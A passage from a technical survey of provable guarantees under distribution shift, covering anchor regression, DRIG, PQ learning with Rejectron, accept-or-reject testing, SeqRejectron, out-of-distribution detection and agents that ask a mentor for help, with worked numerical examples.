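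This is a worst-case guarantee within a radius, but unlike a Wasserstein ball, the set is long in the directions in which the anchors moved the system and has no width in any other direction.

### A worked example of the dial

Consider a simplified version of an example that Rothenhäusler and colleagues use. An anchor A and a hidden variable H both affect the input X, and H also affects the outcome Y:

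X = A + H + e₁

Y = X + H + e₂

In training, A, H, e₁ and e₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The error of a predictor bX is

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H + (1 − b)e₁ + e₂.

Let s be the mean square of A in use, which is 1 in training. The terms are independent, so the loss is

(1 − b)²s + (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

Anchor regression minimizes the same expression with γ in place of s, which gives b = (3 + γ)/(2 + γ). Ordinary regression has γ = 1 and b = 4/3, so its loss is 14/9 + s/9. As γ grows without limit, b approaches 1, the true causal effect of X on Y. At b = 1, the anchor drops out of the error and the loss is 2 for every s.

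| Mean square of A in use (s) | Ordinary, γ = 1 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Causal, unlimited γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.92 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 100 | 12.67 | 3.80 | 2.12 | 2 |

Ordinary regression ties with the causal predictor at s = 4. More generally, anchor regression does better than the causal predictor until s reaches 2 + 2γ, which is more than twice the largest shift that γ covers, so choosing a γ that is somewhat too small does little harm. The loss keeps rising beyond s = 2 + 2γ, with a slope of 1/(2 + γ)², which is small when γ is large.

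In this example, protecting against shifts of any size increases the loss only modestly. If s were known exactly, the best linear predictor would have a loss of 2 − 1/(s + 2). The causal predictor's loss is therefore at most 0.33 higher when s = 1, and 0.01 higher when s = 100. The increase can be much larger in other problems, since it depends on how much of the predictive information comes from the hidden variable.

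The loss increases linearly with s, so the expected loss depends only on the average of s across future uses, and the best γ equals that average. In the earlier calculation, where the chance of a shift larger than t falls as t^(−a), the average is 5 for a = 2.5, so the best γ is also 5. For a = 2 or less, the average is infinite, and the causal predictor is the only linear predictor with a finite expected loss.

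Another way to set γ is to base it on past variation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if the variables follow a joint normal distribution, a γ of 3.84 minimizes the 95th percentile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. This would suit a firm that expects future seasons or batches to vary as past ones did, but it does not help with a season unlike any before.

Errors in recording the anchor also reduce the protection. If the records contain A plus noise of variance 1, a given γ covers s only up to (1 + γ)/2 in this example, so γ = 5 covers s up to 3. With two recordings of A whose errors are independent, one could estimate how much of each is noise and correct for it.

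### Learning from changes in spread

Anchor regression uses only shifts in averages. Suppose that the training data come from two laboratories, and that A is always 0 in the first and has mean 0 and variance 2 in the second. With the laboratory as the anchor, the average error is zero in both laboratories for every b. The penalty has no effect, so however much protection the user requests through γ, the method gives b = 4/3 and its loss at s = 100 is 12.67.

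Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, remove this weakness with a method called DRIG. It takes the environment with the weakest disturbances as a reference and minimizes

loss in the reference environment + γ × average of (loss in each environment − loss in the reference environment).

In the example of the two laboratories, the average difference is (1 − b)², so DRIG finds the same predictors as anchor regression when A is observed directly. The two methods are identical when environments differ only in their averages.

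Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimizes the worst-case squared error over all disturbances v with

E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S₀ + γ × average of (Sₑ − S₀),

where Sₑ is the matrix of mean squares and products of the disturbances in environment e, and S₀ is the same matrix for the reference. The set expands in every direction in which some environment had larger disturbances than the reference. If all the variables have larger disturbances in a second environment, two environments are enough to cover every direction. To find the causal predictor for 30 inputs, anchor regression needs at least 30 environments, while DRIG can do it with two. This requires every input to shift, and neither the outcome nor the hidden variables may do so.

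DRIG still requires the user to choose a shift size. Shen and colleagues say that without data from the target, the user must set γ using expertise, as with the radius in most DRO methods. Setting γ to infinity avoids the choice but has the drawback already described.

### When a hidden cause or the outcome shifts

The causal predictor is known for its robustness to shifts in the inputs. If the hidden variable H shifts by t instead, the loss rises by (2 − b)²t², which is t² for the causal predictor and only 4t²/9 for ordinary regression. With t = 10 and A as in training, the causal predictor has a loss of 102 and ordinary regression has 46.1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated shifts in a hidden cause, and the causal predictor did worse than both ordinary regression and anchor regression at every strength they tried.

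A weight of b = 2 would remove H from the error, but the loss would then be 2 + s, which grows with shifts in A. Removing A requires b = 1, so no predictor of the form bX is protected against unlimited shifts in both variables. More generally, Rothenhäusler and colleagues state that the loss of anchor regression stays finite as γ grows only if some predictor's error is uncorrelated with all the anchors. One can check this condition on the training data, at least for recorded anchors.

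Recording one more variable can improve robustness more than any choice of γ. If the records include W = H + e₃, where e₃ is independent noise with variance 1, the predictor X + W has an error of e₂ − e₃, so its loss is 2 however far A and H shift.

Shifts in the outcome's own mechanism are harder to handle. If Y gains an extra term v in deployment, the error of every predictor bX also gains v, and the loss rises by v² whatever b is. Shen and colleagues note that if both the inputs and the outcome can shift without bound, every linear predictor, including the causal one, has an infinite worst-case error.

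The loss can stay bounded under shifts of any size in the outcome Y if nothing else shifts and one of the inputs is an effect of Y. For example, if a symptom equals Y plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1, using the symptom as the prediction gives an expected squared error of 1 however far Y shifts. This fails when the symptom's mechanism can also shift without limit, as when a new drug suppresses the symptom.

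Shen and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for cases where the inputs can shift without limit but the outcome's disturbance is bounded. If, in training, every input shifts and the disturbances to the inputs and the outcome are independent, the causal predictor minimizes the worst-case risk. The bound affects the size of the worst-case loss but not the choice of predictor, so nobody has to know it before training.

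### Shifts in directions absent from training

Anchor regression and DRIG learn how the system responds to a shift from similar shifts in the training data. If an input never shifted in training, the data cannot fully determine what would happen if it did. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out what a linear method can still guarantee in that case.

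Suppose that an input Z has variance 1 and no environment in training ever shifted it. Ordinary regression of Y on Z gives a slope of 1 and leaves an error variance of 1. The slope could arise because Z causes Y, or because a hidden variable affects both, and the training data fit either explanation equally well. Let β be the true causal effect of Z, and let Z shift in use by an amount with mean square u. The loss of a predictor bZ is then

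(1 − b)² + 1 + u(β − b)².

Suppose β lies between −2 and 2. With b = 1 and u = 100, the loss is 1 if β = 1 and 901 if β = −2. More training data of the same kind would not narrow this range. Kostin and colleagues call the robust risk "partially identifiable" in such cases, because the data determine a set of possible values instead of a single one.

One can still choose the weight b to minimize the worst loss over all possible values of β. For small u, the best weight is between 0 and 1. When u is 0.5 or more, the best weight is 0, so the predictor ignores Z. Its worst-case loss is then 2 + 4u, compared with 1 + 9u for ordinary regression. At u = 100, these losses are 402 and 901.

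Kostin and colleagues prove the general version of this result. When shifts in new directions are large enough, the lowest worst-case risk a linear predictor can guarantee rises in proportion to the mean square of those shifts. The best predictor gives no weight to the new directions, which they describe as abstaining from prediction in them. If there are no shifts in new directions, the lowest worst-case risk levels off as shifts in the familiar directions grow. A linear predictor can therefore keep its risk bounded under shifts of any size only in the directions that the training data cover, unless the effect of the other inputs is known from another source.

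The result depends on the limit on β. Without one, the worst-case risk is infinite for any shift in a new direction, however small, because the causal effect could be arbitrarily large. Someone therefore still has to specify a number, but it limits the strength of a cause, which a doctor or biologist may know more about than the size of a shift. The guarantee fails if the true effect exceeds this limit.

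Existing methods can also do worse than ordinary regression, which has no protection against shifts, when some of the shifts take new directions. Kostin and colleagues found this with anchor regression and DRIG on gene-activity data. Their own predictor did better, although real gene activity may not follow the linear model that the proof assumes.

### Limiting the size of a named shift

Singh et al. and *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* both propose a compromise in which the analyst names the mechanisms that may change and also limits how far they can move. The resulting set of shifts is much smaller than a ball of similar radius because it excludes changes in every other mechanism.

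The aspirin example shows when such a limit changes the decision. At the training hospital, the odds of taking aspirin are 4 to 1 for smokers and 1 to 4 for non-smokers. Suppose that at a new hospital each of these odds may be multiplied or divided by at most some factor. These are the resulting worst-case squared errors for the ordinary model with both features and for graph surgery.

| Largest factor by which the odds may change | Ordinary model | Graph surgery |
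|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.0447 | 0.0460 |
| 2 | 0.0458 | 0.0460 |
| 4 | 0.0472 | 0.0460 |
| 16 | 0.0497 | 0.0460 |
| No limit | 0.0513 | 0.0460 |

Graph surgery protects against arbitrary policies, but if the odds can at most double or halve, it has a higher error than the ordinary model under every permitted policy. If the odds can change by up to a factor of 4, graph surgery has the lower worst-case error. The two worst-case errors are equal when the limit is a factor of a little over 2.

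Someone still has to choose this limit, but it concerns a single habit that hospitals can measure. Prescription records that include smoking status, from even a few other hospitals, would show whether the odds commonly differ by more than a factor of 2. If the records were missing or the hospitals unrepresentative, the table would still show how much error a wrong guess adds. Choosing graph surgery adds 0.0013 compared with the ordinary model if the policy stays the same, while choosing the ordinary model can add up to 0.0057 compared with graph surgery if the policy changes.

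## Proofs for systems that may decline to act

The impossibility proof in the first section applies only to systems that must answer every case, which includes all the methods discussed so far. For a system that may instead hand cases to a person, a useful guarantee has to limit refusals as well as errors.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues define a guarantee of this kind and call it PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the target distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled cases from P and n unlabelled cases from Q. It returns a predictor and a region of inputs on which the predictor will answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, they must satisfy

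(share of cases from P that the system refuses) + (share of cases from Q that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

This has to hold for every P and every Q, even if they do not overlap, so nobody has to choose a radius. The only link between the two distributions is that the same rule determines the labels in both. The rule must belong to a class the learner knows in advance, such as all cut-offs on a line.

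It may seem odd to count refusals on P when the system will work on Q. However, no method can limit refusals on Q in general, because a target made up entirely of new kinds of cases may leave no alternative to refusing. The limit on P is enough to exclude the system that refuses everything, and it carries over to Q to the extent that the two overlap:

refusals on Q ≤ refusals on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

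For example, if the system refuses 1% of cases like those in training and the total variation distance is 0.2, it refuses at most 21% of target cases. The limit on errors holds whatever the distance is.

### Rejectron on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an algorithm called Rejectron achieves this guarantee. Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when the level of a blood marker reaches some unknown cut-off. Of ten training patients, the five with levels 1 to 5 are healthy and the five with levels 11 to 15 are ill. Ten target patients, whose health nobody has checked, have levels 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 13, 14 and 15. Let the tolerance ε be 10%.

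1. Rejectron fits an ordinary predictor. Any cut-off above 5 and up to 11 makes no training errors, so suppose it picks 9.
2. It looks for a rival cut-off that agrees with the predictor on every training patient but disagrees on as many target patients as possible. A cut-off of 6 disagrees on the patients at 6, 7 and 8.
3. Those three are 30% of the target sample, which is more than ε, so the system will refuse all levels from 6 up to 9.
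4. It searches again among the remaining levels. The best rival is now a cut-off of 11, which disagrees only on the patient at 10. That is 10% of the sample and not more than ε, so the algorithm stops.

The system declines to answer for three target patients and answers for the other seven, and at most one of those seven answers can be wrong. This is because the true cut-off is one of the possible rivals. If the true cut-off disagreed with the predictor on more than 10% of the target sample, the search would have continued.

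The system rarely refuses cases from P. The rivals agree with the predictor on every training patient, so the system never refuses a training patient. Each round removes more than ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. A refusal region built from so few rules would probably include a training patient if it covered much of P.

Rejectron can classify some unfamiliar inputs. It would label a patient with a level of 100 "ill", even though that is far above anything in training, because every cut-off that fits the data gives that label. This is correct if the disease follows a cut-off. If a reading of 100 means that the machine has failed, the true rule lies outside the class of cut-off rules and the guarantee does not apply.

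### Why the learner needs unlabelled target cases

A system could instead refuse every input on which two rules that fit the training data disagree. This requires no target sample, but Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that it can mean refusing every input even when the distribution has not shifted.

For example, suppose the true rule answers yes inside some interval and no outside it, and all the training cases are no. Any new value could lie in a tiny interval that contains no training case, so the data don't determine its answer. To be useful, the system must answer in most of the gaps between training cases. But without a target sample, nothing shows which gap the target cases will fall in, and they could all fall in one where the system answers no and the truth is yes.

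A target sample shows where the target cases cluster. If many of them fall in a gap that contains no training cases, the system can refuse to answer in that gap while refusing few cases drawn from P. It can keep answering "no" in the other gaps, where there are few target cases and so few answers that could be wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues show the difference with classifiers trained on eight handwritten lower-case letters. They built a target sample in which half the images were almost identical copies of a few letters that a classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet, which decides what to refuse without using target data, had an error rate of 77%. A simplified version of Rejectron, which learns to distinguish training images from target images, made few errors and refused few ordinary letters. When that half of the sample was capital letters instead, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.8%,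 so target data mattered most against an adversary who repeats known mistakes.

### How much data the guarantee takes

The guarantee depends on n and on the complexity of the class of rules, which d now denotes. This is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs with a fixed direction and 2 for intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron refuses at most a share ε* of cases from P and answers at most 2ε* of cases from Q wrongly, where

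ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

At 95% confidence, the formula gives these limits:

| Complexity d | Training cases, and as many target cases | Refusals on P | Errors on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.4% | 18.7% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10.8% | 21.6% |

Without shift, the error limit for ordinary learning shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Here it shrinks as the square root of d/n, so halving it takes about four times as much data rather than twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate for every class. One can halve the limit on errors by roughly doubling the limit on refusals.

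The error rate is also a share of all target cases, including those the system refuses. If the system refuses 95% of target cases and the error limit is 2.2%, up to 44% of its answers could be wrong. A hospital that relies on those answers would need to know how many cases the system refused.

The limits worsen if no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule errs on a share η of cases in both distributions, no method can guarantee that the error rate and the refusal rate both stay below √(η/8). So if the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, at least one of these rates is 5% or more in the worst case.

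### Putting a price on refusals

Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by giving each refusal a fixed cost instead of limiting refusals on P. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data and picks the refusals that minimize the highest cost any of those rules could produce on the target sample. If a refusal costs 1 and an error costs K, as in the break-even calculation, their bound on the expected cost per case becomes

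total variation distance + K × 2d log₂(3n) / n.

The first term is at most 1, however large the shift is. With K = 1,000, d = 1 and a million cases of each kind, the second term is 0.04, so the expected loss under any shift is at most 1.04, only slightly more than the loss of 1 from refusing everything. The method doesn't require knowing the distance beforehand, and if the distance is 0.1, the expected loss is at most 0.14.

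With 10,000 cases, the second term is about 3, which is worse than refusing everything. Heavier penalties for errors therefore require more data, even when there is no shift.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole sample

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a system might want one verdict on all its patients. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a guarantee for this decision. The learner again gets labelled training cases and unlabelled target cases, then either rejects the target sample or accepts it and returns a predictor. With high probability, two conditions must hold:

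- If the learner accepts, the predictor's error on the target is at most ε.
- If the target inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

The basic test compares moments, which are averages of the features, their squares, their products and so on up to some degree. If any moment differs too much between the training and test samples, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer.

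The proof uses two polynomials, one never below the true rule and the other never above it. If the average squared gap between them is small in training, it must also be small in the target, because that average depends only on the moments. These bounds hold at every input, including those absent from training, so the proof needs no assumption about the target inputs.

This test can reject a sample because of a tiny shift. In the earlier example where one case in a thousand moves from 0 to 1,000, total variation is 0.001, but the average square rises from 0 to 1,000. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) solves this by first removing regions that consist almost entirely of outliers. Its learner accepts shifts with a total variation distance up to roughly the permitted error. For simple rules and standard training distributions,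 the same procedure gave the first PQ learners whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

### What the guarantees cost to compute

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule with the fewest errors on a set of examples, which can be impractical even for simple classes of rules. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the training distribution can be anything, judging whole samples is as hard as judging individual examples, up to a polynomial factor, although it had seemed easier.

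The proof turns a learner that judges whole samples into one that judges single inputs. Whenever the original learner rejects a sample, it has found some difference between training and target inputs, and the new algorithm uses that difference to split the inputs into regions. The algorithm keeps splitting each region until the original learner accepts it or its inputs come almost entirely from one distribution. The final system refuses inputs in regions that come almost entirely from the target distribution.

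As a result, efficient algorithms probably don't exist without assumptions about the training data, even for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. But Klivans and colleagues also find that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently under any two distributions if it can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the target sample.

Other recent work assumes a convenient training distribution and reduces the computing time:

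- Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the accept-or-reject guarantee to neural networks that predict numbers. For some networks with one hidden layer, the running time is polynomial. They prove that one must also assume some limit on how extreme the target outcomes can be.
- Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, find simpler sandwiching polynomials. For rules that combine k halfspaces, the required degree now grows roughly as k⁵ instead of exponentially in k.
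- Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, speed up PQ learning. They look for regions where the predictor gives a certain answer much more often in the target than in training, and refuse them.

For a rule with s alternative combinations of conditions, the last method's running time is the number of features raised to a power. That power used to grow roughly as √s and now grows as (log s)². For s = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, it falls from 1,000 to about 190. This is a large theoretical improvement, but the algorithm would still be far too slow to run.

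Researchers have also changed the standard for a good result when no rule is perfect. Earlier accept-or-reject guarantees allowed an error of λ + opt + ε. Here opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and λ is the lowest sum of training and target error that a single rule can achieve. If the distribution doesn't shift and the best rule errs on 5% of cases, opt is 5% and λ is 10%, so the guarantee allows an error of 15% plus ε.

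*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the extra opt, which reduces the limit in this example to 10% plus ε. Under its new criterion, the predictor may disagree with each rule in the class on target inputs at most as often as that rule errs in training, plus ε. This can be checked without target labels, but converting it into a limit on the actual error still requires λ, which nobody can measure without those labels.

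### Stopping partway through a task

A robot or a car makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting with an algorithm called SeqRejectron. The learner imitates an expert. It has demonstrations from the training environment that include both the situations and the expert's actions. It also has recordings of the same expert in the test environment, but these show only the situations, like dashcam footage without the steering commands.

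A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and many policies can fit the same demonstrations. Suppose a driver recorded on dry roads always brakes 30 metres before a junction. One policy brakes at 30 metres on every road, and another brakes earlier on snow. Both match the demonstrations, so the learner cannot identify the driver's policy from them.

SeqRejectron picks a few policies that fit the demonstrations. One acts, and the others serve as validators. At each step it compares their choices and stops if any validator disagrees with the acting policy. On a dry road the two braking policies agree and the car continues. On snow they disagree, so the car stops before taking an action that the demonstrations don't support.

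The algorithm uses the recordings from the test environment to choose a small set of validators, because if every policy that fits the demonstrations were a validator, some would disagree almost everywhere and the car would hardly move. For each policy that fits the demonstrations, the set must rarely let the car continue past the point where that policy first disagrees. The expert's own policy is one of these, so the car will usually stop before it departs from what the expert would do. Goel and colleagues prove that sets of at most 1/ρ validators, rounded up, can limit late stops to a share ρ of the recordings on average. The algorithm merges several such sets so that the guarantee holds with high probability.

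The guarantee limits two quantities. One is the stopping rate, the share of runs in the training environment that end early. The other is regret, the extra cost compared with the expert, counted in the test environment up to the moment of stopping. With n demonstrations and n recordings, the stopping rate and the regret as a share of the maximum cost of a run are both at most

6 × √(6k ln N / n),

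where N is the number of candidate policies and k is 7 at 95% confidence. This applies to policies that always take the same action in the same situation. The number of steps in a run does not appear in the formula, though longer runs may increase the maximum cost or require more candidate policies. For a million candidates, bringing both limits down to 10% takes about 2.1 million demonstrations and as many recordings.

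Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version with only 30 demonstrations in five simulated environments. An expert took over whenever the system stopped. The third column shows how much of the performance gap this closed between the unprotected policy and the expert.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Share of the gap closed | Training-environment runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Mass 40% higher | 99.8% | 2.4% |
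| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

The expert had also trained in the test environment, so some of this improvement reflects how good the expert was as a fallback. Randomly chosen validators did about as well as carefully chosen ones in every task except Pendulum, which suggests that the theory's selection step often matters little in practice.

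The system also did poorly when a shift did not lead to unfamiliar situations. After a single shove at the start of a BipedalWalker run, it closed none of the gap, because the later situations resembled those in training. In a version of Space Invaders with a different expert, handing over late was worse than never handing over.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs without target data

Many practical systems try to recognise unfamiliar inputs using only the training data. Zhen Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) gives further impossibility theorems, but notes that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice and works out cases where detection is learnable.

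Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can fail even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, however much data the learner has. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in the gaps between familiar ones.

A learner can detect unfamiliar inputs if each one is more than some distance τ from every familiar input. It can then accept all inputs within τ of a training case and refuse the rest. Someone still has to specify τ, but only as a minimum distance. The learner refuses distant inputs however far away they are, so the dangerous ones are those that differ only slightly from familiar cases.

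The amount of data needed can also be a problem. Suppose familiar cases are spread evenly over a range from 0 to 1 in each feature, distance is the largest difference in any feature, and τ is 0.1. Each training case then covers at most a fifth of the range in each feature, so covering all familiar cases takes at least 5¹⁰ (about 10 million) training cases with 10 features and 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) with 20. Real data usually have more structure, which Garov and Chaudhuri suggest may explain why practical detectors work reasonably well on benchmarks.

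They also prove that smoothness can replace the minimum distance. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the probability density of either kind changes gradually, detection is learnable. To say in advance how many training cases are enough, one must also assume that the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Rejectron and SeqRejectron assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Suppose the laboratory in the blood-marker example changes its test, so that the disease now starts at 13 instead of 9. The system will still call a patient with a reading of 12 ill, and nobody can detect the mistake from unlabelled data if the readings are distributed as before. If every label reversed and the inputs stayed the same, the system could accept every patient and misdiagnose them all. Bounds that include λ allow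 for changed labels, but in that case λ would make the bound too large to be useful.

Both algorithms also need a target sample before their guarantees apply. A clinic that sees 200 patients a day would take 50 days to collect a sample of 10,000, and the target could change again in the meantime. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that refusals can still be useful in retrospect, for example if a group of unusual lung scans reveals a new disease. SeqRejectron's requirement is stricter because its recordings must show the expert at work in the test environment, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such recordings may not exist before deployment.

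When the shift is large, the bound puts no useful limit on the share of target cases the system refuses. Many refusals can also come at once, since a new scanner or a snowstorm affects many cases on the same day. Suppose a hospital has enough doctors to review 10% of cases. If the total variation distance is 0.5 and the system refuses 1% of training-like cases, then under the bound it could refuse up to 51% of target cases, about five times what the doctors can handle. One robotaxi fleet's fallback was overloaded in this way.

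The refusals may also fall mostly on certain groups. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where the training data underrepresent some people, as in a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some cases, not using machine learning.

Finally, stopping has to be safe. SeqRejectron's basic guarantee does not count anything that happens after the system stops, so a car that halts in a motorway lane adds no regret after that. A second version counts the whole run but assumes that an expert can take over at any time without penalty. If a refusal can do as much harm as an error, K is 1 in Kalai and Kanade's bound, and being able to refuse gives no protection.

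## Proofs for systems that get help or feedback after deployment

Rejectron needs a sample of target cases before its guarantee applies. A system can also learn about the target distribution while it works, by asking a person what to do or by comparing its predictions with outcomes. Either way, nobody has to estimate the size of the shift in advance. Asking before acting can keep the chance of any disaster low, while comparing predictions with outcomes controls only the average error rate.

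### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that makes T decisions in a row. In each round it sees an input and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T rounds safely, and the agent's regret is

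regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs.

The agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Most theory about learning on the job adds payoffs up instead, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. These are the results of both calculations over 1,000 rounds:

| Payoffs | Sum | Chance of no catastrophe |
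|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.999 in every round | 999 | 37% |
| 0.5 in one round, 1 in the others | 999.5 | 50% |
| 0 in one round, 1 in the others | 999 | 0% |

The usual goal is for the average regret per round to go to zero, which is too weak when mistakes can be catastrophic. Suppose an agent makes √T mistakes in T rounds, and each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. When T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the agent's average loss per round falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 37% to 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

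### What has to carry over between similar situations

An agent that asks only occasionally has to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a on input x, and m(x) the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for some number L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × |x − x′|.

Following the advice for x′ when the input is really x reduces performance by at most L times the distance between them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption local generalization and gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption might fail with distance measured in millimetres, and it would then need a distance measure that places the two spots far apart.

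The agent does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new input lies from those it has asked about. The assumption limits how quickly borrowed advice can get worse with distance, but not how far the inputs may shift. The mentor's policy must not change.

### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can face a near-certain catastrophe as the number of rounds, T, grows. This can happen without distribution shift, since the inputs in their proof are spread evenly between 0 and 1 throughout.

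A numerical version divides the line from 0 to 1 into 10,000 sections and sets L to 1. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 at its middle. Which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another.

An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds gets information on at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

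With one section per round, each section would be so narrow that even a million wrong guesses would leave at least a 61% chance of survival. The general proof therefore uses more sections than questions but fewer than rounds.

### When the agent can become self-sufficient

The construction works because the mentor's policy could follow any of a huge number of patterns. The second result of Plaut and colleagues assumes that the policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the standard online setting, where every mistake can be repaired. The total regret and the share of rounds in which the system asks a question then both go to zero as T grows.

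The inputs can be anything if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on the best learner. Some simple classes fail this condition, such as cut-offs on a line. For classes with only a finite VC dimension, the proof requires that no region of inputs ever becomes more than 1/σ times as common as under a uniform distribution. This limits reweighting, but nobody has to know σ before deployment. The guarantee weakens as σ gets smaller.

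The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. In most rounds it picks a policy at random according to these weights and follows it. It asks for help in a small random share of rounds, and also whenever the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the policy proposes.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk from each one. With one input feature, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/3) while the risk from each falls as T^(−2/3), so the total risk falls as T^(−1/3). In a million rounds, that means about 100 mistakes with a risk of 0.01% each, or 1% in all. The agent asks roughly 100,000 questions, which is 10% of the rounds. The distance rule depends on T, so an agent set up for a longer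 run is more cautious from the start.

The guarantee only makes the agent as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each round, it has a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without one, and so does an agent that matches it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

### Environments with no way back

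The model so far compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, even if the agent's earlier actions caused those inputs. In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the agent's actions determine which states it reaches, sometimes permanently, and nobody resets it. To illustrate the difficulty, they describe an agent without help that can only guess between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

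Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory. Local generalization must hold for the probabilities of reaching each next state. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question both go to zero.

The main idea is that an agent with a low total risk in the earlier model rarely leaves the states the mentor would have reached. If the chance of leaving them is δ, and leaving them loses at most 1 unit of reward per round, the expected loss over T rounds is at most about δT. Since δ goes to zero as T grows, the expected loss per round does too.

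Both shares can shrink very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds fall as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a state:

| Features | Bound after a million rounds | Bound after a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Plaut and colleagues say that an initial dataset could improve these bounds considerably, since their agent learns only by asking questions. They acknowledge that their algorithm needs exact distances between states, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

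*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does not require a measure of the shift's size. All the rewards the agent receives lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs also allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. Familiar plans have a record of good rewards, while an unprecedented plan might lead to −L and offers little extra reward. If the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them.

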